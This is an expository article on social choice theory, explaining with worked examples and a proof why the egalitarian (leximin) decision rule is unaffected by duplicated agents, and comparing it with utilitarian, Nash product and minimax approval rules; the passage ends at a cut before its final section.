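# Clone Independence and Minority Protection in Group Decisions: Why the Egalitarian Rule Ignores Duplicated Agents

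## What is a clone, and what does it mean for a decision rule to ignore one?

Social choice theory, a part of economics and political theory, studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. Its basic object is the decision rule, a procedure that takes in everyone's preferences and returns an outcome. One such rule picks the option with the most votes. Another, the egalitarian rule, makes the worst-off member as well off as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on, an idea with a long history in theories of distributive justice.

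Many group decisions allow compromise. A city can split a budget among several projects, a club can rotate its meeting times, and a lottery can settle matters that can't be split. In such decisions, the egalitarian rule protects even a single dissenter, but it also gives a thousand people with identical preferences the same weight as one person. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin call this property *clone invariance* in *Fair mixing* (2017; published in *ACM Transactions on Economics and Computation*, 2020) and find it "unpalatable" in all the examples that motivate their work.

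### Duplicate options and duplicate agents

In most of the voting literature, a clone is an option on the ballot rather than a duplicated agent. The standard reference is Tideman (1987), *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, which begins with a school election. At the age of twelve, Tideman stood for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle and made sure that her best friend, Charlotte, also stood. Tideman won with 13 of the 36 votes, while Michelle received 12 and Charlotte 11. Now suppose that all of Charlotte's voters had Michelle as their second choice, and all of Michelle's voters had Charlotte as theirs. Without Charlotte on the ballot, Michelle would have won by 23 votes to 13.

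Tideman's definition makes the idea of "similar candidates" exact. A set of two or more candidates, short of the whole field, is a set of clones if no voter ranks an outsider between two of them or level with any of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if it meets two conditions whenever such a set is on the ballot:

1. A member of the set wins if and only if some member of the set still wins after one member drops out.
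2. A candidate outside the set wins if and only if that candidate still wins after any member of the set drops out.

The school election breaks the second condition. Tideman wins with both girls on the ballot and loses with one.

Most rules fail the test. Under plurality voting, where each voter names one candidate, a duplicate splits the vote and hurts the original. Under the Borda rule, where a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks lower, a duplicate can help the original. *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance* (Goto, 2026) gives an example with five voters. Two prefer x to y and three prefer y to x, so y wins by 3 points to 2. Adding a copy of x just below x on every ballot makes x beat y by 7 points to 6, although no voter has changed their mind about x and y. Of the thirteen rules that Tideman examined, only two were independent of clones, and each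 lacked some other property he wanted.

Goto's title shows that the two vocabularies still conflict. In that paper, "clone invariance" means that the set of winners stays the same when a duplicate option enters the race. Plurality voting passes Goto's version of the test if every voter ranks the newcomer immediately below the original, because the newcomer then gets no first places. The trick worked because Charlotte did get first places, eleven of them.

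*Fair mixing* studies clones that are people. It calls a group member a *duplicate agent* if their preferences are identical to another member's, and asks what happens to the decision when one is added. This question differs from Tideman's, and the intuitions about it are opposite. Charlotte's candidacy gave the class no new information about how its members compared Tideman with Michelle, so it is hard to defend a rule that lets her entry decide between them. An additional voter does add information, because one more person wants a certain result. Whether a rule should respond to that is open to argument, and most familiar rules do.

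### The model

Aziz and colleagues use a deliberately simple model that goes back to a 2003 working paper by Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong, *Collective Choice under Dichotomous Preferences*, published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2005. The model has a finite group of n agents and a finite list of possible outcomes. Each agent either likes or dislikes each outcome, with no finer gradations. The model leaves out agents who dislike every outcome, because they play no part in any of the rules.

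The group then chooses a *mixture*, which gives each outcome a nonnegative share, with the shares adding up to 1. The shares can be the probabilities of a lottery that picks one outcome, the fractions of time for which each outcome is in force, or the parts of a budget that go to each project. Aziz and colleagues mention a city that divides money between a library, a sports centre and a concert hall; a club that schedules its weekly meetings around its members' other commitments; and a public broadcaster that divides airtime among languages or types of programme. They start from the view that choosing only one outcome in decisions like these is unfair on its face. They contrast these decisions with high-stakes, infrequent votes, where a single outcome is the natural thing to want and randomising is a second best.

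An agent's *utility* is the total share that the mixture gives to the outcomes she likes. If she likes outcomes a and c, and the mixture gives 0.5 to a, 0.3 to b and 0.2 to c, her utility is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. This is the probability that an outcome she likes is drawn if the mixture is a lottery, or the fraction of the time that she is content if it is a time-share.

Like-or-dislike preferences with utilities that add up cannot represent outcomes that are worth more together than apart, such as a concert hall that few people will visit unless the city also pays for a bus line. Aziz and colleagues concede that their assumption fits the broadcasting and library examples less well than the club, where members care only about how many meetings they can attend. But the preferences are easy to collect, since a ballot only needs a tick beside each acceptable option. *Approximate Strategyproofness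 in Approval-based Budget Division* (Aziz, Lederer and Vollen, 2026) still uses the same definitions, with "candidates" for outcomes and "approves" for likes.

### Three rules and a hundred residents

Three rules mark out the territory.

- The *utilitarian rule* chooses the outcome with the largest total utility, which in this model is the outcome that most agents like. If several tie, it averages over them.
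- The *egalitarian rule* chooses the mixture that is best by *leximin*: list the agents' utilities from lowest to highest, prefer the list with the higher first entry, and if the first entries tie, compare the second entries, and so on. The list (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) beats (0.2, 0.4, 1.0).
- The *Nash product rule* chooses the mixture that maximises the product of all the agents' utilities.

Suppose a local television channel serves 100 residents and divides its airtime among sport, music and chess. Of the residents, 59 like only sport, 40 like only music and one likes only chess. Let s, m and c be the respective shares of airtime.

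The utilitarian rule maximises 59s + 40m + c. Moving an hour from music or chess to sport always raises this total, so sport gets all the airtime. The egalitarian rule first maximises the utility of the worst-off resident, which is the smallest of the three shares. Because the shares add up to 1, the smallest can be at most one third, and it reaches one third only when all three are equal. Each type of programme therefore gets one third of the airtime.

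The Nash product rule maximises s⁵⁹ × m⁴⁰ × c. It is easier to maximise the logarithm, 59 log s + 40 log m + log c. Extra airtime raises the logarithm at the rate 59/s for sport, 40/m for music and 1/c for chess. At the best mixture these rates must be equal, since otherwise moving airtime from one type of programme to another would improve it. The shares are therefore 59 per cent for sport, 40 per cent for music and 1 per cent for chess.

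So the chess player's programme gets nothing under the first rule, a third of the schedule under the second and, if the channel broadcasts around the clock, about a quarter of an hour a day under the third. Moulin's lecture slides, *Fair Mixing and participatory democracy* (2024), use the words "fatal flaw" for two of the rules, the utilitarian rule because it ignores minorities entirely and the egalitarian rule because it ignores how many people share a preference.

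The shares are equal thirds because no resident likes two types of programme. When tastes overlap, the egalitarian rule can give a result quite different from an equal split among outcomes. Moulin gives an example with five agents and five outcomes. Agent 1 likes only d, agent 2 likes c, d and e, agent 3 likes a and b, agent 4 likes a and c, and agent 5 likes b, d and e. The utilitarian rule picks d, which has three supporters. The egalitarian rule gives half to a and half to d, so every agent gets a utility of one half. No other choice could make the worst-off agent better off, because agents 1 and 3 like no outcome in common, so their utilities cannot add up to more than 1.

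### Clone invariance

The definition can now be exact. Take any group N of agents and any list of outcomes, and let f(N) stand for what the rule selects. (Strictly, f(N) may contain several mixtures, if they all give every agent the same utility.) Pick any agent i in N, and let j be a newcomer who likes exactly the outcomes that i likes. A rule satisfies *clone invariance* if

f(N ∪ {j}) = f(N)

for every group, every list of outcomes, every i and every such j. Read from right to left, the equation covers departures as well: if j leaves and i stays, nothing changes. Repeating the step covers any number of newcomers.

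The proviso that someone like j is already present matters. Before the chess player moves into the area, the egalitarian rule gives half the airtime to sport and half to music. After she arrives, sport, music and chess each get a third. Adding a second chess player, or a thousandth, has no further effect, because duplicating an entry in the list of utilities doesn't change the leximin comparison of any two mixtures.

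The table shows the shares under each of the three rules as the number of residents with each taste changes. Shares are listed in the order sport, music, chess.

| Residents who like sport, music, chess | Utilitarian rule | Egalitarian rule | Nash product rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59, 40, 1 | all sport | one third each | 59%, 40%, 1% |
| 59, 60, 1 | all music | one third each | 49.2%, 50%, 0.8% |
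| 59, 40, 1,000 | all chess | one third each | 5.4%, 3.6%, 91% |
| 118, 80, 2 | all sport | one third each | 59%, 40%, 1% |

The utilitarian column shows why the definition has to say "every". Under the utilitarian rule, adding one music lover to the original town changes nothing, and neither does adding ten. Adding nineteen produces a tie at 59, which splits the airtime in half, and adding twenty gives music the whole schedule. Rules that usually give the same result after one person is added are very common, since most single votes in most elections decide nothing. Clone invariance is much stronger because it requires that no number of duplicates ever changes the outcome in any situation. Unlike the utilitarian rule, the Nash product rule shifts the shares a little with every newcomer in the example.

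Options can also be duplicated in this model. Two outcomes are duplicates if exactly the same agents like both. If the channel lists football and athletics separately, and the same 59 residents like both, their utility depends only on the sum of the two shares. A rule in this model determines only each agent's utility, so listing the sports separately makes no difference. Moulin therefore includes indifference to "clone outcomes" among the features built into the definition of a rule.

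Duplicate options don't affect the result even in a tie, if the rule is worded correctly. Suppose there are 50 sport fans and 50 music fans, and sport is again listed under two names. Averaging over the most popular *outcomes* would give sport two thirds of the airtime. Aziz and colleagues instead average over the distinct utility profiles, so sport and music get half each. Tideman had raised the same concern about approval voting, where a random draw among tied candidates would favour the side with more copies. Because duplicate options have no effect under this wording, any difference that duplicates make between the three rules comes from duplicate agents.

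### Copying one agent and copying everyone

The last row of the table doubles the whole town, and no column changes. This property is separate from clone invariance and far less controversial. Tideman calls a rule *homogeneous* if repeating the entire list of preferences any number of times leaves the set of winners the same. All the rules in Tideman's survey are homogeneous. Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2025), in *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins*, regard homogeneity as highly compelling. They remark that it would be hard to justify a rule to voters if the result could change because each of them had brought along a twin who voted the same way.

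They can name hardly any exceptions, and the one they cite is the Dodgson rule, after Charles Dodgson, who wrote as Lewis Carroll. It scores each candidate by the smallest number of swaps between neighbours on the voters' ballots that would make that candidate beat every rival head to head, and the lowest score wins. Because swaps come in whole numbers, the scores do not all grow in proportion when the electorate doubles, so the order of the candidates can change. With four voters, a candidate who ties a rival 2–2 needs one swap to win, and a candidate who trails 1–3 needs two. With eight voters, the tie becomes 4–4, which still takes one swap to break, while 1–3 becomes 2–6, which takes three. The word "absurdity" in the title of McCabe-Dansted's *Dodgson's Rule Approximations and Absurdity* (2010) comes from the economist H. P. Young, who in 1977 thought this behaviour absurd. The exception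 is missing from Tideman's survey only because the survey covers a simplified version of the rule, without the rounding.

Clone invariance implies homogeneity, because one can double a town by adding a duplicate of each resident in turn. The reverse does not hold, as the utilitarian and Nash product rules show. Doubling the town doubles every total that the utilitarian rule compares and squares every product that the Nash product rule compares, so neither rule's best mixture changes. But adding twenty duplicate music lovers and copying nobody else changes the result under both rules.

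The two properties also differ in how much information about the group a rule can use under each. Tideman points out that if a rule is homogeneous and disregards voters' names, its result depends only on the fraction of voters who cast each type of ballot. The result of a clone-invariant rule depends only on which preferences occur at least once. With three types of programme there are seven possible preferences, one for each way of liking at least one of them. A channel that follows the egalitarian rule would need to know which of these seven its residents hold, but not how many residents hold each.

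## Why does the egalitarian rule treat identical agents as one?

Repeating a number in a list never changes the list's smallest number. The smallest entry of (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) is 0.2, and it is still 0.2 in (0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and in (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The sum and the product do change, so duplicates count under the utilitarian and Nash product rules.

If the egalitarian rule only makes the group's lowest utility as high as possible, adding a duplicate agent doesn't change which mixture is best. The duplicate gets the same utility as the original from every mixture, so each mixture's lowest utility stays the same. Tang, Wang and Zhang (2020), in *Price of Fairness in Budget Division for Egalitarian Social Welfare*, use this simpler definition of the rule and remark that it treats voters with the same ballot as one voter.

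Radunović and Le Boudec (2006) point out in *A Unified Framework for Max-Min and Min-Max Fairness with Applications* that maximising only the minimum can leave someone worse off than necessary, even when helping that person would harm nobody. The full egalitarian rule, leximin, avoids this by also comparing the later entries. But those entries can change when an agent joins. For example, duplicating the first agent in (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) lowers the second-lowest entry from 0.5 to 0.2. The fact that a duplicate leaves the minimum unchanged is therefore not enough to show that duplicates have no effect on the full rule.

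### Raising the floor in rounds

One way to see it is to follow the computation. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin define the egalitarian mixture by a procedure that works in rounds, starting from the lowest utility. Each round has three steps:

1. Find the highest level t for which some mixture gives every remaining agent at least t. In the first round, all agents are remaining agents. In later rounds, the mixture must also preserve the levels that earlier rounds have fixed.
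2. Find the agents who are stuck at t, because no mixture that meets the conditions of step 1 gives them more. Fix their utility at t.
3. If any agents remain, start another round with them.

At least one agent gets stuck in every round. If none did, each remaining agent would have a mixture that met the conditions and gave her more than t. The average of these mixtures would then give every remaining agent more than t, since she gets at least t from each mixture and more than t from one. This is impossible because t is the highest level that all of them can reach together. A group of n agents therefore needs at most n rounds.

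Step 1 is a linear program, meaning that it maximises a quantity subject to linear inequalities. There is one inequality per agent, which requires the shares of the outcomes she likes to add up to at least t. A duplicate agent repeats an inequality that is already on the list, so she does not rule out any mixture. The highest level is therefore the same in every round, the same agents get stuck (the duplicate along with the original), and the procedure ends with the same mixtures.

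Treating identical agents as one also makes the rule easier to compute. In their 2026 paper on budget division, Aziz and colleagues said they limited their experiments to 100 voters and 10 candidates partly because they had to solve linear programs repeatedly. With 10 candidates there are only 1,023 possible ballots, so even a city with a million voters would need at most 1,023 inequalities.

### A club with four members, and then thirteen

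Suppose a club rotates its weekly meeting among Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. Ann can come on Monday or Tuesday, Bea only on Wednesday, Carl on Monday or Wednesday, and Dana on Tuesday or Wednesday. Each member's utility is the fraction of meetings they can attend.

In the first round, Ann and Bea set the limit. They have no day in common, so their utilities add up to 1 and the lower of the two is at most 1/2. It reaches 1/2 only if half the meetings are on Wednesday and the other half on Monday or Tuesday. Ann's and Bea's utilities are now fixed at 1/2, but the club can still choose how to divide the non-Wednesday meetings between Monday and Tuesday.

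In the second round, Carl's utility is 1/2 plus Monday's share, and Dana's is 1/2 plus Tuesday's share. The two shares add up to 1/2, so the lower of the two utilities is highest when Monday and Tuesday get 1/4 each. Carl and Dana then both have utility 3/4.

Now nine more people join, all with Carl's timetable. The first round still puts half of the meetings on Wednesday. In the second round, the inequality for Carl appears ten times and the inequality for Dana once, and the solution is again a quarter each for Monday and Tuesday. If the club moved every Tuesday meeting to Monday, the ten could attend every meeting and only Dana would lose. The egalitarian rule keeps the Tuesday meetings because the change would leave Dana with 1/2.

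But a single newcomer with a different timetable can cause that change. If Eve joins and can come only on Monday, Monday and Wednesday must each have half of the meetings for Eve and Bea to get 1/2 each.

| Members | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Ann | Bea | Carl | Dana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Bea, Carl, Dana | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| The four and nine duplicates of Carl | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
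| The four and Eve | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

The club example also shows why each round requires a utility of at least t, rather than exactly t. No schedule gives all four original members the same utility. Carl could match Bea only if there were no Monday meetings, and Dana could match Bea only if there were no Tuesday meetings, but ruling out both days would leave Ann with nothing. Radunović and Le Boudec compare the method of rounds with a simpler method called water-filling, which raises everyone's utility at the same rate until someone's can't rise further. Water-filling is much faster, but they give examples in which it finds no solution and the method of rounds does.

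The egalitarian rule sometimes needs only one round. In an example from Aziz and colleagues, two of seven voters like only a, three like a and b, one likes b and c, and one likes only c. The voters who like only a have no outcome in common with the voter who likes only c, so a and c get half each and all seven voters have a utility of 1/2. Five of the seven like a, but the result would be the same if there were one voter of each type.

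### A condition that never counts heads

The rounds show that duplicates have no effect, but they do little to explain what distinguishes the final result from other outcomes. An idea from computer networking, where engineers have to share limited capacity among many users, helps with this. An allocation is *max-min fair* if any alternative that gives one user more must take something from another user who has no more than the first.

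Radunović and Le Boudec give an example in which two computers send data to the same receiver. The first computer's own link carries up to 7 units, the second's carries up to 3, and both share a final link that carries 8. The max-min fair allocation is 5 units for the first computer and 3 for the second. The second computer's link limits it to 3 units, and the first could get more than 5 only by pushing the second below 3.

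Let U be a list of utilities that some mixture achieves, where U(j) is agent j's utility. The list U is max-min fair if, whenever another achievable list V gives some agent j more than U(j), it also gives some agent k less than U(k), where U(k) ≤ U(j).

The egalitarian list always meets this condition, because the group can average mixtures. Let U be the egalitarian list, and suppose that some alternative V raises agent j without lowering anyone whose utility under U is at most U(j). Blend the two mixtures, using a great deal of the one behind U and very little of the one behind V. The blend is itself a mixture, and each agent's utility under it is the same blend of her two utilities. Compared with U, the blend has these effects:

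- Agents whose utility was at most U(j) lose nothing, and agent j gains.
- Agents whose utility was above U(j) may lose a little. If the portion of V is small enough, they all stay above U(j).

When the utilities in the blend and in U are each sorted from lowest to highest, the blend has the higher entry at the first place where the two lists differ, so leximin prefers the blend to U. But U was the best list by leximin, so no such V can exist. Radunović and Le Boudec prove this for a wider class of problems, including some in which the average of two achievable utility lists may not be achievable.

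The egalitarian list is the only achievable list that is max-min fair. Suppose two different lists U and V both were. Among the agents who get different utilities under the two, let U(j) be the lowest utility that either list gives to any of them. Then V raises j, so V must lower some agent k with U(k) no higher than U(j). That makes V(k) lower than U(j), which was supposed to be the lowest. The rounds end at this list because their result is also max-min fair. If an alternative raised an agent who got stuck at t without lowering anyone at t or below, mixing in a small portion of it would have raised her above t during her own round.

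Averaging also explains why the egalitarian rule never has to break a tie between different lists of utilities. *Lexicographic Optimization* (Abernethy, Schapire and Syed, 2024) gives a short proof that two different lists cannot both be best if their average is available, because the average beats both. For example, leximin ranks (0.3, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.3) equally, and ranks (0.5, 0.5) above both.

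### The proof

Let U be the egalitarian list for a group N, and suppose an agent d joins with exactly the same preferences as agent i. Every mixture gives d the same utility as i, so the lists that the larger group can achieve are the old lists with i's entry repeated at the end. In particular, U becomes U⁺, which adds the entry U(i) for d.

If an alternative raises any member of the larger group above U⁺, it raises some member j of the original group, because raising d raises i by the same amount. Since U is max-min fair for N, the alternative must lower some k in N with U(k) no higher than U(j). Because k is also in the larger group, U⁺ is max-min fair there. The egalitarian list is the only max-min fair list, so U⁺ is the egalitarian list of the larger group. Exactly the same mixtures produce U⁺ and U, so f(N ∪ {d}) = f(N).

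The proof works because max-min fairness does not depend on how many people gain or lose. An alternative is rejected if even one person who loses is no better off than those who gain, whether one person or a thousand would gain. Conversely, a gain for one badly off person outweighs losses to a thousand people who remain better off than she is.

### The ranking of two mixtures can change

The egalitarian rule is clone invariant, but the shorter, plausible explanation in the 2017 preprint of *Fair mixing* (Aziz et al.) is false. According to the preprint, the rule has this property because duplicating one agent's entry never changes how leximin compares two lists of utilities.

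With three agents, leximin ranks the list (0.2, 0.4, 0.6) above (0.4, 0.2, 0.5). Sorted, the lists are (0.2, 0.4, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.5), which tie on the first two entries, and the first list has the larger third entry. Duplicating the first agent adds another 0.2 to the first list and another 0.4 to the second, so the sorted lists become (0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5). Leximin now ranks the second list higher because its second entry is larger.

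The reversal can occur with ordinary preferences. Suppose a television channel has four viewers, and each likes only one type of programme: sport, music, chess or news. One schedule gives 10 per cent of the airtime to sport, 20 to music, 30 to chess and 40 to news. Another gives them 20, 10, 25 and 45 per cent. With four viewers, leximin prefers the first schedule because its third-lowest share is 30 per cent rather than 25. If a second sport fan arrives, leximin prefers the second schedule. A channel that had to choose one of these schedules, and could not combine them, would change its decision because of the duplicate.

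When mixing is allowed, neither schedule wins. Their average gives 15 per cent each to sport and music and beats both schedules, with or without the second sport fan, and an equal split into quarters beats the average. The average of the two three-agent lists, (0.3, 0.3, 0.55), also beats both lists, because its lowest entry is higher than either of theirs. A duplicate can change the order among losing lists, but the winner beats every other list with or without the duplicate.

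### Agents who are almost identical

Clone invariance concerns exact copies, but real people are rarely identical. To study almost identical agents, we can let each agent give each outcome any value between 0 and 1, instead of only liking or disliking it. Her utility is then the average of these values, weighted by the outcomes' shares. Exact duplicates still have no effect, because the argument above depends only on the fact that averaging two mixtures averages every agent's utilities.

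Suppose a newcomer's value for each outcome differs from agent i's by at most δ. Her utility then differs from i's by at most δ under every mixture of outcomes. Let m be the lowest utility in the old group under the egalitarian rule. If the group keeps its old mixture, the newcomer gets at least m − δ and everyone else still gets at least m. The egalitarian rule maximizes the lowest utility, so the new minimum is at least m − δ. It cannot be above m, because no mixture gives every old member more than m. The minimum therefore falls by at most δ, and the same bound holds for any number of such newcomers.

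The rest of the group has no such protection. Suppose a channel divides its airtime between film and drama. One viewer values both at 0.5, and another values film at 1 and drama at 0.6. The first viewer gets 0.5 from any schedule, so the egalitarian rule gives all the airtime to film and the second viewer gets 1. Adding an exact duplicate of the first viewer would not change this. But suppose the third viewer instead values drama at 0.5 and film at 0.499. If the channel shows only film, this viewer has the lowest utility, 0.499. Moving airtime to drama raises it slightly, so the egalitarian rule now gives all the airtime to drama. The third viewer gains 0.001, while the second drops from 1 to 0.6.

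The minimum stays at 0.5, as the bound requires. The jump occurs because leximin gives absolute priority to the worst-off person, however small the gain. The jump would be just as large if the newcomer valued film at 0.499999. Abernethy and colleagues cite two papers, from 2021 and 2022, that criticised leximin as a standard of fairness because small disturbances can make its result unstable.

They also address a related problem, errors in the computation. A computer solves each round only approximately, and for some sets of achievable lists even a tiny error can lead to a final answer far from the true one. But they prove that when the set consists of all weighted averages of a finite number of points, as it does for mixtures of a finite number of outcomes, the answer can be made as close as desired to the true one by making the error in each round small enough. How small depends on the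 problem. In the example with film and drama, 0.001 is too large, because a program that allowed that error in each round could return either schedule.

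## Does the egalitarian rule ignore duplicates in every kind of decision?

The egalitarian rule does not ignore duplicates in every kind of decision. The proof that duplicate agents have no effect relies on two features of the television and club examples: the group can average any two outcomes, and a newcomer uses up no resources, since a second chess player watches the same programme as the first. Many decisions lack one of these features. A town electing one mayor cannot average two candidates, and a guest who joins a dinner eats some of the food.

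### Choosing a single outcome

Suppose 60 members of a club like only option A and 40 like only option B. The club must choose one option, with no lottery and no rotation, so each member's utility is either 1 or 0.

*Maximin*, the simpler version of the egalitarian rule that compares options only by their lowest utility, gives a tie here because each option leaves somebody with 0. It would also give a tie if 99 members liked A and one liked B. Under maximin, one option beats another only if every member likes the first and at least one dislikes the second, so the number of people on each side never matters.

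Leximin goes on to compare the later entries. Sorted from lowest to highest, the list for A has 40 zeros followed by 60 ones, and the list for B has 60 zeros followed by 40 ones. The lists first differ at the 41st entry, which is 1 for A and 0 for B, so A wins.

The same happens with any two options. If d members dislike an option, its sorted list has d zeros followed by ones, and leximin ranks the list with fewer zeros higher. With like-or-dislike preferences and a single outcome, leximin therefore picks the outcome that the most agents like. This is approval voting, the rule that Aziz and colleagues adapt to define the utilitarian rule. The egalitarian and utilitarian rules gave very different schedules in the television example, but they coincide when the group can't mix outcomes.

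| Rule | 60 like A, 40 like B | 60 like A, 70 like B |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin, one outcome | tie | tie |
| Leximin, one outcome | A | B |
| Leximin, mixtures allowed | half each | half each |

The proof fails here because neither option is max-min fair. Replacing A with B raises 40 people from 0 to 1, and the only people who lose are those who had 1. B fails for the same reason. An even mixture of the two would be max-min fair, but the club can't choose it.

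Group size matters less under leximin when utilities can take many values. Suppose option A gives 90 people a utility of 1 and ten people 0.3, while option B gives the 90 people 0.4 and the ten people 1. Leximin chooses B because its lowest utility is 0.4 rather than 0.3, and it would still choose B if the 90 were 90,000. Group size only breaks ties. If B gave the 90 people 0.3, the lowest utilities would tie, and leximin would choose A because fewer people would be at the bottom. Like-or-dislike preferences have only two levels of utility, so all options that somebody dislikes tie for the lowest utility, and group size decides between them.

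### Several decisions at once

Some groups settle several issues together, as a faculty council does over a year. This case lies between a single vote and a freely divisible mixture, and Lackner, Maly and Nardi (2023) study it in *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions*. Each issue has one winner, and a voter's satisfaction is the number of issues that go her way.

In an example from Lackner and colleagues, 100 voters decide four issues, each with the same three candidates. On every issue, 66 voters approve only a, 33 approve only b, and one approves only c. The utilitarian rule gives all four issues to a. Maximin accepts any result in which each candidate wins at least once, including one in which c wins two issues, which they call "rather questionable". Leximin gives two issues to a, one to b, and one to c.

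Here the size of each group affects only who gets the fourth issue. If 34 more supporters of b joined, b would have 67 supporters to a's 66, and the fourth issue would go to b. The single supporter of c would keep her one issue either way. The next table extends the example to other numbers of issues.

| Number of issues | Won by a (66 voters) | Won by b (33 voters) | Won by c (1 voter) |
|---|---|---|---|
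| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 52 | 18 | 17 | 17 |

Leximin divides the issues equally among the camps and gives any remainder to the larger ones, so two camps never differ by more than one issue, however unequal their sizes. That difference is the whole decision when there is only one issue, but less than 2 per cent of it when there are 52, as with a club's weekly meetings over a year. As the decision is split into more issues, the result approaches the equal thirds of the mixture, and duplicates gradually lose their influence.

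### A library on a road

When a single outcome is already a compromise, duplicates have no effect even without mixing. Suppose 90 people live at the west end of a ten-kilometre road and 10 live at the east end. The town will build one library, and everyone wants it as near as possible.

Putting the library at the midpoint, five kilometres from everyone, makes the longest walk as short as possible. This location is max-min fair, because moving the library towards one end harms the people at the other end, who are no better off than those who gain. The best location is still the midpoint if the 90 become 900, or if 89 of them move away.

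The total distance is smallest at the home of the median resident, which is at the west end. From there the residents' walks add up to 100 kilometres, against 500 from the midpoint. Each kilometre the library moves east shortens the walks of the ten people at the east end by 10 kilometres in total and lengthens the others' by 90. The median stays at the west end while the majority lives there, and jumps to the east end once the majority changes.

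### Electing a committee

*A minimax procedure for electing committees* (Brams, Kilgour and Sanver, 2007) applies the logic of the midpoint to elections with several winners. Each voter approves as many candidates as she likes. The Hamming distance between her ballot and a committee is the number of candidates she approves who lose plus the number she doesn't approve who win.

The usual method elects the candidates with the most approvals. Brams and colleagues show that this minimises the sum of the voters' distances, so it corresponds to the median. *Minimax approval voting* minimises the greatest distance instead.

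In its plain form, minimax approval voting ignores duplicates, because repeating a ballot can't change the greatest distance between a committee and any ballot. *Minimax approval*, an entry on the voting-methods wiki Electowiki, gives an example with six seats. One hundred voters approve A, B and C, another hundred approve D, E and F, and one voter approves G, H and I. A proportional committee would have A, B, C, D, E and F. The minimax committee takes two candidates from each list, so the single voter gets as many seats as either group of one hundred.

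Botan, de Haan and colleagues (2021), in *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation*, make the same observation about groups that answer several linked yes-or-no questions. When two agents disagree, an egalitarian rule selects a compromise, which doesn't shift if more agents join one side. They also examine another egalitarian rule, which minimises the largest gap between any two agents' distances from the result. Duplicates don't affect that rule either, since a copy of an agent creates no new gap. The two rules can conflict. In one example, a group can choose a result at distances 1 and 3 from its two members, or a result at distance 4 from both. The maximin rule chooses the first, and the rule that minimises gaps chooses the second, which is worse for both members.

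Brams and colleagues do not recommend the plain form. They multiply each distance by a weight before looking for the greatest, and they consider two kinds of weight:

- The *count weight* of a ballot is the number of voters who cast it.
- The *proximity weight* of a ballot is that number divided by the sum of the distances from the ballot to every voter's ballot.

They prefer proximity weights, which give less influence to voters whose ballots are far from everyone else's.

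In their first example, one voter approves only candidate 1, one approves candidates 1 and 2, and two approve candidates 1 and 3. The proximity weights of the three ballots are 1/3, 1/5 and 2/3. The weighted distances are 0, 1/5 and 2/3 for the committee with only candidate 1, and 1/3, 2/5 and 0 for the committee of candidates 1 and 3. The second committee wins because its greatest weighted distance is lower. The table also gives the result when only one voter approves candidates 1 and 3, to isolate the effect of the duplicate.

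| Weights | One voter approves 1 and 3 | Two voters approve 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | candidate 1 | candidate 1 |
| Count | candidate 1 | three-way tie: 1 alone; 1 and 3; 1, 2 and 3 |
| Proximity | candidate 1 | candidates 1 and 3 |

So identical ballots count in the version that Brams and colleagues propose, and for more than one might expect. In their description, voters travel from their own ballots at speeds inversely proportional to their weights, and the winning committee is the first point that all of them have reached.

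The road example works the same way. With no weights, the two groups travel at the same speed and meet in the middle. With count weights, the 90 people move at one ninth of the speed of the ten, and the groups meet one kilometre from the west end. With proximity weights, the west end has a weight of 90/(10 × 10) and the east end has 10/(90 × 10), a ratio of 81 to 1, so the groups meet about 120 metres from the west end. When there are only two kinds of ballot, proximity weights are therefore proportional to the squares of the camps' sizes.

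Voters who almost agree gain much less. In another of the paper's examples, the committee can have any size, ten voters each approve a different set of three candidates out of five, and an eleventh approves nobody. All ten are closer to a committee of all five candidates (distance 2) than to an empty one (distance 3). But no two of their ballots match, so each has a proximity weight of only 1/27, against 1/30 for the eleventh voter. The greatest weighted distance is 5/30 for the full committee and 3/27 for the empty one, so the procedure elects nobody. Brams and colleagues accept that when the aggrieved voters are as isolated as this one, it may be better to satisfy the large majority.

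Even with one seat to fill, the number of approvals does not always decide the winner. Suppose four voters approve {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 3, 4}. Candidate 1 has three approvals and the others have two each, so leximin with like-or-dislike preferences elects candidate 1. Minimax approval voting, with or without weights, elects one of the other three. If candidate 1 wins, the fourth voter's ballot is at distance 4, because she loses three candidates she approves and gets one she doesn't. If candidate 2 wins, the greatest distance is 3. The two rules disagree because Hamming distance counts every approved candidate who loses, although only one can win. Brams and colleagues remark that such a result may seem "bizarre", but they do not conclude that the most approved candidate should always win a single seat.

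### The Game Theory Society's election

In 2003 the Game Theory Society elected 12 new council members from 24 candidates by approval ballot. The 161 voters approved about ten candidates each, and the 12 candidates with the most approvals won. Brams and colleagues used the ballots to work out whom minimax approval voting with proximity weights would have elected.

Minimax approval voting would have kept eight of the twelve winners and replaced those in 7th, 10th, 11th and 12th place with the candidates in 13th, 14th, 15th and 24th place. The candidate in 24th place had the fewest approvals, 31, while every actual winner had at least 69. Without a fixed number of seats, the usual method would have elected the five candidates whom a majority approved. Minimax approval voting would have elected eight: the top four and those in 9th, 11th, 13th and 15th place.

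These results show that concern for the most distant voters can change a third of the winners in a real election. However, they provide almost no evidence about duplicates, because 24 candidates allow about 16.8 million possible ballots and only two of the 161 voters cast identical ones.

Brams and colleagues found that removing the one voter who approved all 24 candidates would not have changed the minimax result, whether or not the number of seats was fixed. They infer that a single outlier is unlikely to matter in an electorate of 100 or more. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one voter in one election, and their example with eleven voters shows that an outlier can decide the result in a small group.

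### Duplicates who take a slice

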